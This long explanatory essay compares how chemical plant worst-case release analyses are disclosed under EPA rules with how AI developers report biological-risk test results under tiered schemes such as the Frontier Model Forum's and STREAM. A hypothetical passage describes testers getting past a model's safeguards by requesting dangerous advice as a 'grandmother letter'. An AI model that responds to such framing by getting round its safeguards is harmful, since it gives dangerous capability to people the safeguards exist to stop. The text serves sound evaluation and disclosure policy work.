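The disputed part of each plan is the off-site consequence analysis, which estimates what a release would do beyond the plant's fence. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), EPA and the Department of Justice's proposed version of the rule that still governs access, describes what the analysis contains. For the worst case, a plant assumes that the largest quantity of a chemical in any single vessel or pipe escapes, under pessimistic assumptions about the weather. It may count on passive barriers, such as a dike around a tank, but not on active equipment, which needs power or a person to operate it. A model then calculates the distance at which the poison, blast or heat falls to a set level. Plans can also describe a more likely "alternative" release, for which the plant may count on active safety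 equipment too.

Because the wind could blow from any direction, the distance becomes the radius of a circle around the plant, known as the vulnerable zone. A circle with a 2-mile radius covers about 12.6 square miles (π × 2²) and, with 1,000 residents per square mile, contains about 12,600 people. Doubling the radius would quadruple both numbers. The plant reports the radius, the number of residents, and whether the circle contains places such as schools and parks. A real cloud would drift to one side, so a single leak would probably hurt far fewer people than the circle contains.

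A consequence analysis shows whom a release could hurt but not how likely one is, the reverse of England's flood map. A careful plant and a careless one with the same tank in the same place would report the same worst case. A plant can shrink its circle by keeping less of the chemical in one vessel, but not by training its staff better, so publishing the circle rewards only some kinds of safety. EPA responded that people should read the analysis together with the rest of the plan, where the accident history and the prevention programme give some idea of how well the plant controls the hazard. A score on an AI capability test should likewise be read with evidence of how well the developer controls the hazard.

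### The FBI's objection and the 1999 law

EPA designed the plans as electronic forms, and many members of an advisory committee wanted the agency to put them all on the internet. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and other law enforcement and intelligence bodies objected because they feared that anyone in the world could search the worst-case analyses for a target, anonymously and without leaving a record. EPA agreed to post the plans without the analyses. But recent amendments to the Freedom of Information Act might still have forced it to give electronic copies of the analyses to anyone who asked.

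Congress dealt with this in August 1999 by passing the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. The Act exempted the analyses from freedom-of-information requests for at least a year. In that time the government had to assess the risks and benefits of disclosure and then write a rule on access. The Department of Justice assessed how much internet publication would increase the risk of terrorism and other crime, and EPA assessed how much public disclosure would encourage plants to prevent accidents. The two agencies wrote the rule together.

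Government officials could see the analyses for their work, but an official who wilfully gave them out illegally faced criminal penalties of up to $1 million for violations in a single year. Officials could still tell a resident everything in an analysis, as long as they did not hand over the relevant pages of the plan, reproduce their format or give access to EPA's database. They also could not publish a state or national ranking of plants based on the analyses. Plants could still release their own analyses, and nearly all of them had to hold a public meeting or post a notice summarising the results by February 2000. The plan's executive summary, which briefly describes the possible effects of a release, stayed public.

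The reason for this distinction is that facts about one plant mainly help the people who live near it, while a sortable list of 15,000 plants is more useful to someone still choosing a target. But journalists and campaigners also want to know which plants are worst, and EPA expected much of the public pressure on plants to come from that kind of comparison.

### EPA's evidence for openness

EPA began by reporting that, between mid-1994 and mid-1999, plants under the rule had about 1,900 serious accidents, which killed 33 people, injured 8,300 and made 221,000 evacuate or take shelter. Almost 80% of these accidents happened at plants already subject to a federal workplace standard intended to prevent them, and EPA concluded that the country needed to do more. The 80% figure is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks, because if most of the dangerous plants come under the standard,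 most of the accidents will happen there however well it works.

The agency had better evidence that few people ask for information that is available only on request. Local emergency planning committees received about 3,500 requests a year for information about hazardous chemicals. That averaged about one request for each of the country's 3,200 or so committees, and one for every 160 of the roughly 560,000 facilities that reported to them. Very few people attended the public meetings required by the 1999 Act, even when residents received individual invitations. Companies had more success taking the information to places where people already were, such as a shopping mall.

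Scorecard, a website run by the campaign group Environmental Defense, was far more popular than the committees. It drew over half a million page views a month, or more than 6 million a year, about 1,700 times the number of requests the committees received. But one visitor can open many pages, and EPA claimed only that the public was at least 250 times as likely to look at Scorecard's data as at the committees'. Scorecard also offered different information, drawing on the Toxics Release Inventory, which covers emissions, whereas the committees mostly held records of what plants kept on site.

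Another website, RTK-Net, is a fairer comparison because it offered the same emissions data in raw form. It drew 240,000 searches a year, or 20,000 a month. Scorecard ranked each plant within its county, its state and the nation, and explained how the chemicals could affect people's health. EPA took the difference in traffic as evidence that people use information more when someone has interpreted it for them. This is plausible, even though searches and page views are different measures. But traffic measures interest, and EPA had not tested whether Scorecard's visitors understood what they read. The flood map experiments give reason not to assume that they did.

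EPA also argued that publicity makes plants safer. Reported emissions in the Toxics Release Inventory had fallen 43% since 1988 while industrial production had risen 28%, so emissions per unit of output had fallen by about 55%. EPA saw a broad consensus that companies had cut their emissions because the data were published and then analyzed by campaigners and the press.

The figures do not prove that publicity reduced emissions. Every plant in the inventory had to publish, so the national total cannot be compared with emissions from similar plants that kept theirs secret. Industry was also under pressure from other parts of the Clean Air Act, and cutting waste can save money. Plants report their own emissions, sometimes from estimates, so a change in estimating method could account for part of a reported fall. EPA claimed only that publicity was one of several causes.

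To isolate the effect of publicity, the agency looked at plants that newspapers had labelled the worst polluters, and found that they had cut their emissions much more than the rest. Critics replied that this compared large plants with small ones and lumped together plants that worked in different ways. A plant can also get onto a list of the worst polluters partly because it had an unusually bad year, and its emissions will probably fall the next year whether or not newspapers report on it. In the final version of *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), the Department of Justice and EPA answered that even plants with fairly low emissions had cut them more after bad press. This meets some of the criticism, but newspapers do not choose plants at random, and a plant in the news may also be cutting emissions because of inspections.

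Reportable accidents at plants under the rule fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to *Proposed Rule Doesn't Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, a comment to EPA by Chernila and Pacenza (2026) on behalf of a network of environmental researchers and professionals. The number of plants fell by only 7%, so accidents per plant fell by about 41%. This is nearly as large as the fall in toxic emissions, but it happened while the worst-case analyses were hard to see. It is therefore risky to credit publicity with the fall in emissions because the dates match, since the same reasoning would credit secrecy with the fall in accidents.

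EPA's last piece of evidence was that many state and local officials would not pass on consequence information, or even obtain it, for fear of accidentally breaking the 1999 Act. The Act punished only wilful disclosure, and it let officials share the facts in their own words. But a local committee volunteer who is deciding whether to answer a neighbour's question may remember the million-dollar fine better than the exemptions. Anyone writing disclosure rules has to expect people to withhold more than the rules require, especially when there is no penalty for withholding.

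### The Justice Department's case for restriction

The Department of Justice (2000) concluded that there was a "real and credible" risk that terrorists would try to cause a chemical release in the foreseeable future. It reasoned that terrorists increasingly wanted to kill large numbers of people, that weapons capable of doing so were hard to obtain, and that attacking a plant might look easier. Many plants stood close to large populations. In almost half of the worst-case scenarios for toxic chemicals, more than 1,000 people lived inside the circle, according to a passage from the assessment that Chernila and Pacenza quote.

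No criminal or terrorist had yet caused such a release at an industrial plant in the United States. However, law enforcement had twice in the previous two years caught domestic groups planning one, and attackers abroad had succeeded. These plots are good evidence that some people had the motive. But the groups planned them without access to the database, so the plots do little to show that publication would have made a difference.

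The department's more important argument was that the database would offer "one-stop shopping", letting an attacker compare 15,000 plants and pick the most damaging target. This resembles the attention hazard described earlier. EPA believed that a skilled and motivated person could work out a plant's consequence analysis fairly easily from public data, while ordinary residents would not. It took this as a reason to publish, since secrecy would mostly keep the information from residents. But analysing one plant is much less work than analysing 15,000, and some would-be attackers have neither the skill nor the patience for even one. Restricting access would probably do little to stop a capable organisation, but more to stop people acting on their own.

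The department also thought it mattered how people got the information. Someone who has to show identification may decide not to ask, and if an attack does happen, investigators have a record of who looked at what. The internet offered neither safeguard, and if anyone could take away a paper copy, someone would soon scan it and put it online.

Several commentators complained that neither assessment put a number on anything. The agencies replied that they had little time and no sound basis for estimating the chance of either an accident or an attack. This was a fair defence, but it left a large hole, as a rough calculation shows. The 33 deaths in five years come to 6.6 a year. Suppose publication prevented a tenth of them, or 0.66 deaths a year, and suppose that an attack would kill 1,000 people. Publication would then cost more lives than it saved if it raised the yearly chance of an attack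 by more than

0.66 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00066

or about 1 in 1,500. Nobody in 2000 could have said whether the true increase was ten times larger than this or ten times smaller. The sum also leaves out injuries and, more seriously, the possibility of an accident on the scale of Bhopal, which five years of American records would be unlikely to contain. If publicity made such an accident even slightly less likely, the balance could tip back towards openness.

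### The compromise of 2000

The two agencies proposed a rule in April 2000, received 68 written comments, and published the final version on 4 August. They tried to let residents learn about a few plants while making it hard for anyone to collect information on thousands. The EPA and Department of Justice fact sheet *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000) explains the arrangement to the public.

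At least 50 federal reading rooms across the country held paper copies of the full analyses. Some accepted visitors without an appointment, while others required readers to call at least three days ahead and give a name, a telephone number and the plants of interest. On arrival, readers showed government photo identification, signed in, and certified that the visit would not take them over the limit of ten plants in a calendar month. The ten could be anywhere in the country, but at that rate one person would need 125 years to read the analyses of all 15,000 plants. Readers could take handwritten notes but could not copy the pages by machine or take them away.

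In addition to the ten, anyone who proved they lived or worked locally could view the analysis for every plant in their local emergency planning committee's area, and for any plant outside that area whose circle reached into it. The rule also encouraged local committees, fire departments and state agencies to show residents the same pages, but it did not require them to, and EPA had just found that many officials were afraid to.

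The rest of each plan was to go online, together with the parts of the consequence analysis least useful to a criminal, such as the safety systems that the plant had counted on in its calculations. A resident could read from home about a plant's accident history and precautions, but not how far its worst case reached. This probably suits someone who wants to discuss safety with the plant's managers, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether to worry.

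For that person the agencies created the Vulnerable Zone Indicator System. Someone enters the address of a home, school or workplace and learns whether it might lie within the zone of at least one plant. The reply doesn't include the plant's name, the chemical, the distance or the number of people at risk. It does include directions for finding the names of the plants, and the person can then visit a reading room. People without internet access could get the same answer by telephone or post. The service is still running, and EPA's *Vulnerable Zone Indicator System* page, last updated in October 2026, says that replies are sent by e-mail.

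The address lookup is the cleverest part of the compromise because it answers the question a resident would actually ask. But a "yes" doesn't distinguish a house beside the fence of a badly run plant from one at the far edge of a well-run plant's circle. The circle has a sharp boundary, like a flood zone, but doesn't imply a probability as a flood zone does. A "yes" may also be too common to mean much. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, from an environmental law group that campaigns for stricter rules, says more than 175 million Americans live under the threat of a chemical disaster. If that is roughly the number of people inside the circles, the lookup would return "yes" for about half the country.

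The arrangement is a form of tiered disclosure, which AI developers now also use for some of their test results. Here, though, members of the public could reach the most sensitive tier without special credentials if they had time, transport and a willingness to sign their names. These requirements deter attackers, but they also deter a night-shift worker who lives two hours from the nearest reading room. In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal for new rules, EPA acknowledges that even large states have few reading rooms, generally far from the affected communities. (The proposal also gives the limit as ten plants a year, although the 2000 rule allowed ten a month.) The local committees are an uncertain substitute, since in a 2023 survey about 2,550 were active and about 1,240 were inactive or of unknown status.

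### The data tool and the 2026 proposal

EPA eventually withheld more than Congress had asked it to. The 1999 Act restricted only the consequence analyses, but by 2022 EPA had acknowledged limiting public access to the whole database of plans. A resident who wanted the parts the Act had left unrestricted had to visit a reading room, find a helpful official or file a freedom-of-information request.

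The rules for the plants themselves changed with each administration. In January 2017, under President Obama, EPA required plants to give chemical hazard information to anyone who asked, within 45 days. Most of the 2017 rule never took effect. The first Trump administration cancelled the information requirement in 2019, citing the Justice Department's assessment and arguing that even public facts become more useful to criminals when someone gathers them in one place. In 2024, under President Biden, EPA restored the requirement but limited it to people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. Six miles was a sensible limit, since 90% of the worst-case circles for toxic chemicals have a radius of that length or less.

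In March 2024 EPA also launched the RMP Public Data Tool, a website with a map that showed most of the information Congress had never restricted but left out the consequence analyses. The second Trump administration took the tool down in April 2025, according to Chernila and Pacenza. Coming Clean, an environmental health group, dates the removal to May and says that independent researchers have since rebuilt both the search tool and the map from EPA's data. The information is therefore still public, and an attacker who looks for it can find the copy, but residents who trust EPA's website may conclude that no information is available.

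The February 2026 proposal would restore a reduced version of the tool and write it into the regulations. For each plant, it would show its chemicals' names and safety data sheets, past accidents, planned emergency exercises, how the plant would notify people of a release, and how to reach the local committee. It would have no map, and users could search only by county or plant name. Plants would no longer have to answer requests from their neighbours or provide information in other languages.

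Some of this improves on making residents write to each plant. A public website works for people who don't know which plant to ask about, and it leaves no awkward record of who asked. Knowing how a plant would raise the alarm is also more useful to a household than knowing a worst-case radius. EPA cites a 2025 review which found that any education before an incident improved people's knowledge and their intention to act, and that more intensive training did more. But a list of chemicals is not training, and people who intend to act may not do so.

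The limits on searching are harder to defend. EPA says they balance openness against security. Having to search county by county would not much hinder someone willing to plan an attack. But a resident near a county line could easily miss a plant on the other side, and without a map might not realise that a company with an unfamiliar name is half a mile away. If the aim is to slow down people comparing thousands of plants while helping those who want to know about one place, a search by address would work better.

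EPA offers little evidence that the tool endangers anyone. It says it knows of no new data linking publication of the sensitive information in the plans to more crime or more deliberate releases. It also says the Toxics Release Inventory has made facility and chemical information easily accessible to the public without increasing security risks. Chernila and Pacenza argue that the fear of crime has been "repeatedly refuted". They cite EPA's statement that it knows of no new data, and add that the Justice Department's report is more than 25 years old. They also note that a study EPA has cited found no terrorist event since the 1970s in North American process industries, excluding transport and pipelines.

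That goes too far, because the worst-case analyses have never been freely available online, so the absence of attacks cannot show that publishing them would be safe. The restrictions may have prevented attacks or been unnecessary. A study of events may also leave out foiled plots like the two that the Justice Department described. The argument is much stronger for the data tool, which never contained the worst-case analyses. The Toxics Release Inventory is the closest thing to a direct test of publishing such a tool, and its long, apparently harmless history favours publication.

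Cost is also a weak reason for cutting back. EPA estimates that the 2024 information requirements cost $12.8 million a year, which Chernila and Pacenza divide among 11,510 plants to get $1,112 each. Small businesses may bear a heavier burden than the average plant, but the sum is still modest. Concern about cost is also a reason to have EPA run one website instead of making every plant answer letters, and so to keep the tool online.

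Chernila and Pacenza also complain that people had to comment on changes to a tool they could no longer open. They argue that access would have helped both neighbours and emergency crews in the March 2026 explosion at the Valero refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, whose plan had gone offline with the tool. Their argument is more convincing for the neighbours, because the law gives emergency officials their own access to the plans.

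Their most interesting objection is that EPA treats a release as catastrophic when it argues for secrecy, but not when it decides how much safety to require. The same proposal would drop a requirement that some refineries and chemical makers adopt safer technologies, because EPA says the cost is too high for the benefit it can demonstrate. The two positions can be consistent, since a danger can be grave and a particular remedy still poor value. But a plant that keeps less of a dangerous chemical has a smaller worst-case circle on the map, threatens fewer people, and makes a less attractive target, so it can publish its analysis with less worry. Spending money to shrink the hazard therefore reduces the conflict between openness and security, which rules on access can only manage.

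EPA has asked for views on a more drastic option, closing the data tool for good. It says communities and emergency responders might then lack critical information. Closing it could also violate the Freedom of Information Act, which requires the agency to post records online once people have requested them three times and are likely to request them again.

The comment period closed on 11 May 2026, and EPA has not finalised the proposal. EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*, last updated in July, still lists the tool as offline. The 2024 rule remains in effect. Unless EPA changes it first, plants will have to start answering their neighbours' requests by 10 May 2027, according to Mondaq's legal summary, *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

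## Biological-risk tests: what developers put in their public reports

A report on a biological capability test can reveal part of the method for making a weapon, whereas a map of the area a chemical plant's worst-case accident could affect may show an attacker where to strike but not how. To find out whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon, testers have to identify the steps that would defeat a beginner, write questions about them, and prepare correct answers for marking. The better these questions measure the dangerous ability, the more useful they are to someone who wants to make a weapon.

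Delaying publication doesn't help much either. Details of a software flaw become far safer to publish once the product's maker has fixed it, but a test question about a disease may still be unsafe to publish years later because there is no equivalent fix.

Dangerous biology also looks a lot like ordinary biology. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous requests as normal research, so it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. People who write test reports face the same problem, because a passage that helps a vaccine researcher judge a test may also help an attacker.

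### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

Leading developers worked out a common approach through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of a test report into three tiers, each for a different group of readers. Some items can change tier depending on the test result.

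| Tier | Items that normally stay in this tier | Items that may move, depending on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question, field of biology, outline of the method, who took part, limitations, full methods and results for public benchmarks | Models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers, other developers and key suppliers | Detailed methods | Full threat models, detailed interpretation, techniques for drawing out a model's ability |
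| Private: the developer and others responsible for safeguards | Training data, private test sets | Specific weaknesses of a model |

A threat model describes who might do harm, with what means and by what route. The public tier may name the field, such as virology, but the Forum notes that some testers may want to hide even that if the result is worrying.

The tiers are deliberately cautious, with information going to a wider group only when there is high confidence that it won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard. The Forum calls the scheme preliminary and records some disagreement. Many of the experts it consulted wanted developers to publish the techniques they use to draw out a model's full ability, because a low score means little if the testers hardly tried. Others objected, so the Forum put the techniques in the middle tier. It sensibly suggests that developers could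 still publish the number of hours they spent.

However, the Forum's examples of trusted readers for the middle tier are mostly people who build, test or regulate AI. The examples leave out hospitals and vaccine makers, which would have to cope with an attack.

### One result in three versions

Sourdough is a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology because it depends on live cultures and beginners often fail at it. Suppose a developer worries that its new model, Loaf 3, could teach anyone to bake it. Testers write 120 questions about failed loaves, and 20 professional bakers average 60% on them. With its safeguards off, Loaf 3 gets 84 right, or 70%. With them on, it refuses almost everything and gets 6 right, or 5%. The testers then find that they can get past the safeguards by requesting the advice as a letter from a grandmother, which raises the score to 54 right, or 45%.

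| Tier | What the developer would write |
|---|---|
| Public | "We tested whether Loaf 3 could help a beginner rescue a failed sourdough, using 120 written questions. It scored 70% without safeguards (95% interval 62% to 78%) and 5% with them. Twenty professional bakers averaged 60%. We rate the danger high before safeguards and low after them. Answering questions is easier than baking." One example question follows, with the type of flour blacked out. |
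| Trusted networks | "Our main worry is a beginner with a home oven and $200 who cannot keep a starter alive. Loaf 3 answered 63 of 70 questions about starters correctly, but only 21 of 50 about shaping. We gave it web search and spent 80 hours improving our prompts." |
| Private | "The grandmother letter gets past the safeguards and raises the score from 5% to 45%." The developer also keeps the full set of questions and answers here, with details of the baking texts in the training data. |

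The public version is useful but incomplete. It compares the model with people, separates the results for the two safeguard settings and states that answering questions is not the same as baking. It leaves out the grandmother letter because the Forum would keep a specific weakness private until the developer has fixed it or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed.

That is right for the wording of the trick but not for its effect on the score. Public readers learn that safeguards cut the score from 70% to 5% and will probably conclude that the safeguards work, while the developer knows that the trick raises the score back to 45%. If the developer cannot yet publish that figure, it should at least state that the 5% applies only to people who don't try to get round the safeguards.

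### When the result decides how much to publish

Eight of the 18 items in the Forum's scheme can change tier depending on the test result. If Loaf 3 had scored 30%, the developer could have published the breakdown by topic with little worry. At 70%, a would-be baker could learn from the same breakdown that the model is good with starters, so the developer doesn't publish it. The public therefore gets less detail about more dangerous models.

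The Forum's basic reason for withholding findings is that some can be hazardous, for example by confirming that a particular new threat is real. This is a strong reason to withhold such a finding, but a weaker one to withhold a score or a comparison with experts, since neither contains instructions. The Forum's test for wider sharing also counts only the harm from disclosure, while a cautious rule should count the harm from silence too.

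The Forum also reports that some experts think a developer should publish more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check that claim before they relax. A developer that admits the model has the ability has fewer people to convince, and may choose to publish only an overall risk level.

This is sensible up to a point, but a developer that admits the danger usually also claims that its safeguards contain it, and outsiders need to check that claim just as much. When a developer publishes less about what a model can do, it should publish more about how well the safeguards held, including how long testers spent attacking them. The Forum's scheme has no separate item for this. It mentions risk levels before and after safeguards, but these give the conclusion without the evidence.

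Silence can also give away the result. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models have some dangerous ability, and that a developer always withholds the details for those. Suppose it also withholds them for 8 of the 80 harmless models, to protect trade secrets. Someone who sees that the details are missing can then work out the chance that the model is dangerous:

20 ÷ (20 + 8) ≈ 71%

Before noticing the gap, the same person would have put the chance at 20%. If the developer had withheld details for half the harmless models, the chance would be 20 ÷ (20 + 40), or about 33%. Readers can therefore infer more from missing details when a company is normally open, and attackers can do the same calculation.

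The rules for American chemical plants avoid this problem by restricting public access to every plant's worst-case analysis in the same way, so the restriction gives no clue to which plants are most dangerous. AI developers could similarly commit in advance to publishing a minimum set of facts whatever the result, such as the score, the human comparison, the safeguard settings and the decision. They could still withhold the test questions, provided they did so for weak and strong models alike.

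When a developer publishes a model's overall risk level, readers can infer little from a missing detail, because they already know the model is dangerous. But they can't judge how dangerous it is. In 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its "High" biological rating as a precaution, stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It then gave gpt-5-thinking the same rating. Acting before the evidence is conclusive is wise, but the rating, like the edge of a flood zone on a map, doesn't show how close the result was to the threshold.

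A precautionary rating may also shorten the report for reasons unrelated to hazardous information. In its September 2026 model report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that once it has suitable protections in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. This saves the testers effort, but the public loses a measurement that could have shown how fast the danger was growing.

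Anthropic has so far continued to report publicly on its most capable models. In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that its judgment on novel weapons was "much less clear" than for earlier models, and that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic published this highly unwelcome finding about its own product, although the Forum's scheme would have allowed it to move even a main finding out of public view.

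### STREAM: a checklist with a way to withhold

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, treats sensitive details differently. Its three lead authors each expanded a co-author's earlier checklist, then merged their drafts and revised the result using comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people used a late draft to score two recent model reports, to see whether different readers would reach similar verdicts, and the team clarified the wording where needed.

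The first version covers question sets on chemistry and biology, and has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What readers should be able to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test concerns, what score would be worrying, and what a typical question looks like |
| Test construction and marking | 9 | How many questions there were, who wrote the answers, and how reliably people or software marked them |
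| Elicitation | 3 | Which version the testers used, with which safeguards, and how hard they tried to bring out its full ability |
| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, and how they changed under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, who disagreed, how long staff had to consider the results, and what they expect next |

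Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion fully and half a point for meeting it partly. The points measure how well the developer described its tests, so a thorough account of a bad test on a dangerous model could get full marks.

Developers can withhold hazardous details without losing points if their report says they have shown the missing material to an independent party, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that party about it. A redacted example question also counts, as long as readers can still see how hard it is.

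This seems better than the Forum's approach because the public gets an outsider's assessment in place of the missing detail. A developer who hides the grandmother letter would have to find an outsider willing to confirm that the testing was thorough. That confirmation is less reliable if the outsider had little time or depends on the developer for future access, but readers can at least see who gave it.

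SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, has stricter rules for its own reports. Its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* sets much the same limits on redaction as Charnock and colleagues proposed, so a developer cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also keeps some tasks entirely private and checks for contamination by comparing scores on those tasks with scores on tasks it has shared.

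### Scores with and without safeguards

The three scores for Loaf 3 describe what different people could get from the same model. Someone who stole it and removed its safeguards would have a model that scores 70%. The model scores 5% for someone who asks plainly and 45% for someone who knows the grandmother trick. Publishing only the 70% or only the 5% would mislead readers.

McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing both ways. They also want developers to describe how hard testers tried to get round the safeguards, and their sample passage mentions 240 hours of work. Without such a number, a report that testers could not get past the safeguards might be based on only an afternoon's work.

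"Without safeguards" can mean several things, however. A developer can switch off the filters that block certain requests, but the model may still refuse because of its training. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, but Anthropic's testers found that refusals lowered some scores. For several tests, they used an earlier "helpful-only" version, which was not trained to refuse harmful requests.

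Removing that training can damage the model. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI model that scored better on two tests with safeguards than without them. Anthropic suspects that its helpful-only version had worse scientific judgement than the finished Mythos 5.1. Poor judgement was one of its reasons for concluding that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, so this flaw would make the model look safer than it is. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence in the conclusion, but that it saw similar weaknesses in the finished model.

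Test scores can also mislead when safeguards are on. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share one underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) adds that when Fable blocks a biology request, another model, Opus 5, answers instead. A biology test run on Fable might therefore measure Opus 5 on many of the questions. Testers should report how many questions the safeguards blocked and what the user received in each case.

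Counting blocked requests is a poor substitute for testing the filters on requests known to be dangerous or harmless. Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early use, and Anthropic considers the newer model's safeguards just as robust. The drop could mean that the filters now block fewer harmless requests, which would help researchers, or that they also block fewer dangerous ones. Only testing with known requests could distinguish the two.

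### What three reports from 2025 left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. All three reports were from spring 2025 and were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately, then resolved any disagreements with the third. The researchers also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

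Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. The reporting on individual tests met far fewer. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one test but 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. Developers could therefore improve their reports by copying one another. For example, Google gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals.

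Gemini 2.5 Pro's report gave no human scores for comparison, so it showed only that the model did somewhat better than its predecessors. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, they found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one of the tests, though, the experts had taken a harder version, which makes the model look better by comparison.

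The format of a test can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the virology test when they had to choose one right answer. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later required them to select every right answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology.

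None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. They gave no example questions, no full account of how testers drew out the model's ability, and no concrete statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. The lack of examples is particularly hard to excuse because even the Forum, which is otherwise cautious, wants a redacted example in the public tier. Anthropic described one private test only as 33 questions about biological weapons, so readers can't tell whether the questions test recall or planning. With so few questions, a score near 50% would also have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

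Reed and colleagues judged these reports by a standard that they had helped write and that didn't exist when the companies published the reports. Other graders might be more lenient, but they would probably agree on whether a report contains an example question.

### What had changed by 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report fills some of these gaps. On the virology test, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 out of 1, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. On two longer virology tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. For newer tests, Anthropic gives the time limit, the computing budget and the number of attempts, and on one of them it compares the model with 57 skilled people. Anthropic also reports that two chemistry experts found the model about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a score of zero.

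The biology section also has no example question, even a redacted one. Anthropic refers readers to earlier reports for details of the older tests, whereas STREAM requires those details in the same document. Anthropic also gives conflicting accounts of which version it tested. In its summary, it writes that it ran all the evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it writes that several scores came from the earlier helpful-only version, but it does not identify which of the automated scores those were.

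Anthropic had also updated the software for the virology test, and disclosed how scores changed. The older Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 under the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower under the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic reasonably treats such differences as unimportant, but without the disclosure, a reader might have mistaken a change in the test for a change in the models. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, also from September, has a dated list of revisions, including updates to some of its alignment tests. Every developer could keep a similar list for its biology tests.

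The hardest gap to close is the lack of information about what would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic publishes a notable score for each automated test, but no rule for combining them. Mythos 5.1 reached at least the first such score on both tests related to novel weapons, and Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. The two results are consistent because the tests cover skills that are necessary but not sufficient for developing such weapons. Anthropic relied instead on experts, who found that the model had few new ideas, judged strategy poorly and made errors that only a specialist would catch. Readers still don't know how much more capable the experts would have had to find the model for Anthropic to reach a different conclusion.

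The question came up again with Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes results from an exercise in which experts used the model to write research plans. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees that the model probably falls short of the threshold, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. A developer could answer in a sentence, for instance by naming the feasibility score that would make it reconsider, and could revise that figure later if it explained why.

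Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Because thresholds change, anyone comparing Anthropic's conclusions across several reports has to check whether the model or the threshold changed.

The most promising development is the use of harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had biologists work with AI specialists to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of other biologists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise. For Mythos 5.2, the exercises involved rare-earth metals and viruses that infect bacteria. A developer can describe such tasks openly because a reader who learns how to protect a crop has learned something useful. But someone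 has to judge how well skill at the harmless task predicts skill at the dangerous one, and that judgement may depend on details that nobody should publish.

An outside check would help with that. SecureBio has published its own report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. Several outside organisations supplied, ran or marked tests for Mythos 5.1, but the biology section of Anthropic's report includes no independent verdict on its overall conclusion.

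## Claude Mythos Preview: publishing the results of a model held back from the public

Software security, unlike biology, has an established way to publish dangerous findings. Under coordinated disclosure, a product's maker hears of a flaw before the public does. In April 2026 Anthropic applied this practice to a whole AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. It announced the model and published test results, but not the details of most of the flaws the model had found. Selected organisations could use the model to repair their own software before attackers had a similar one.

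### How coordinated disclosure works

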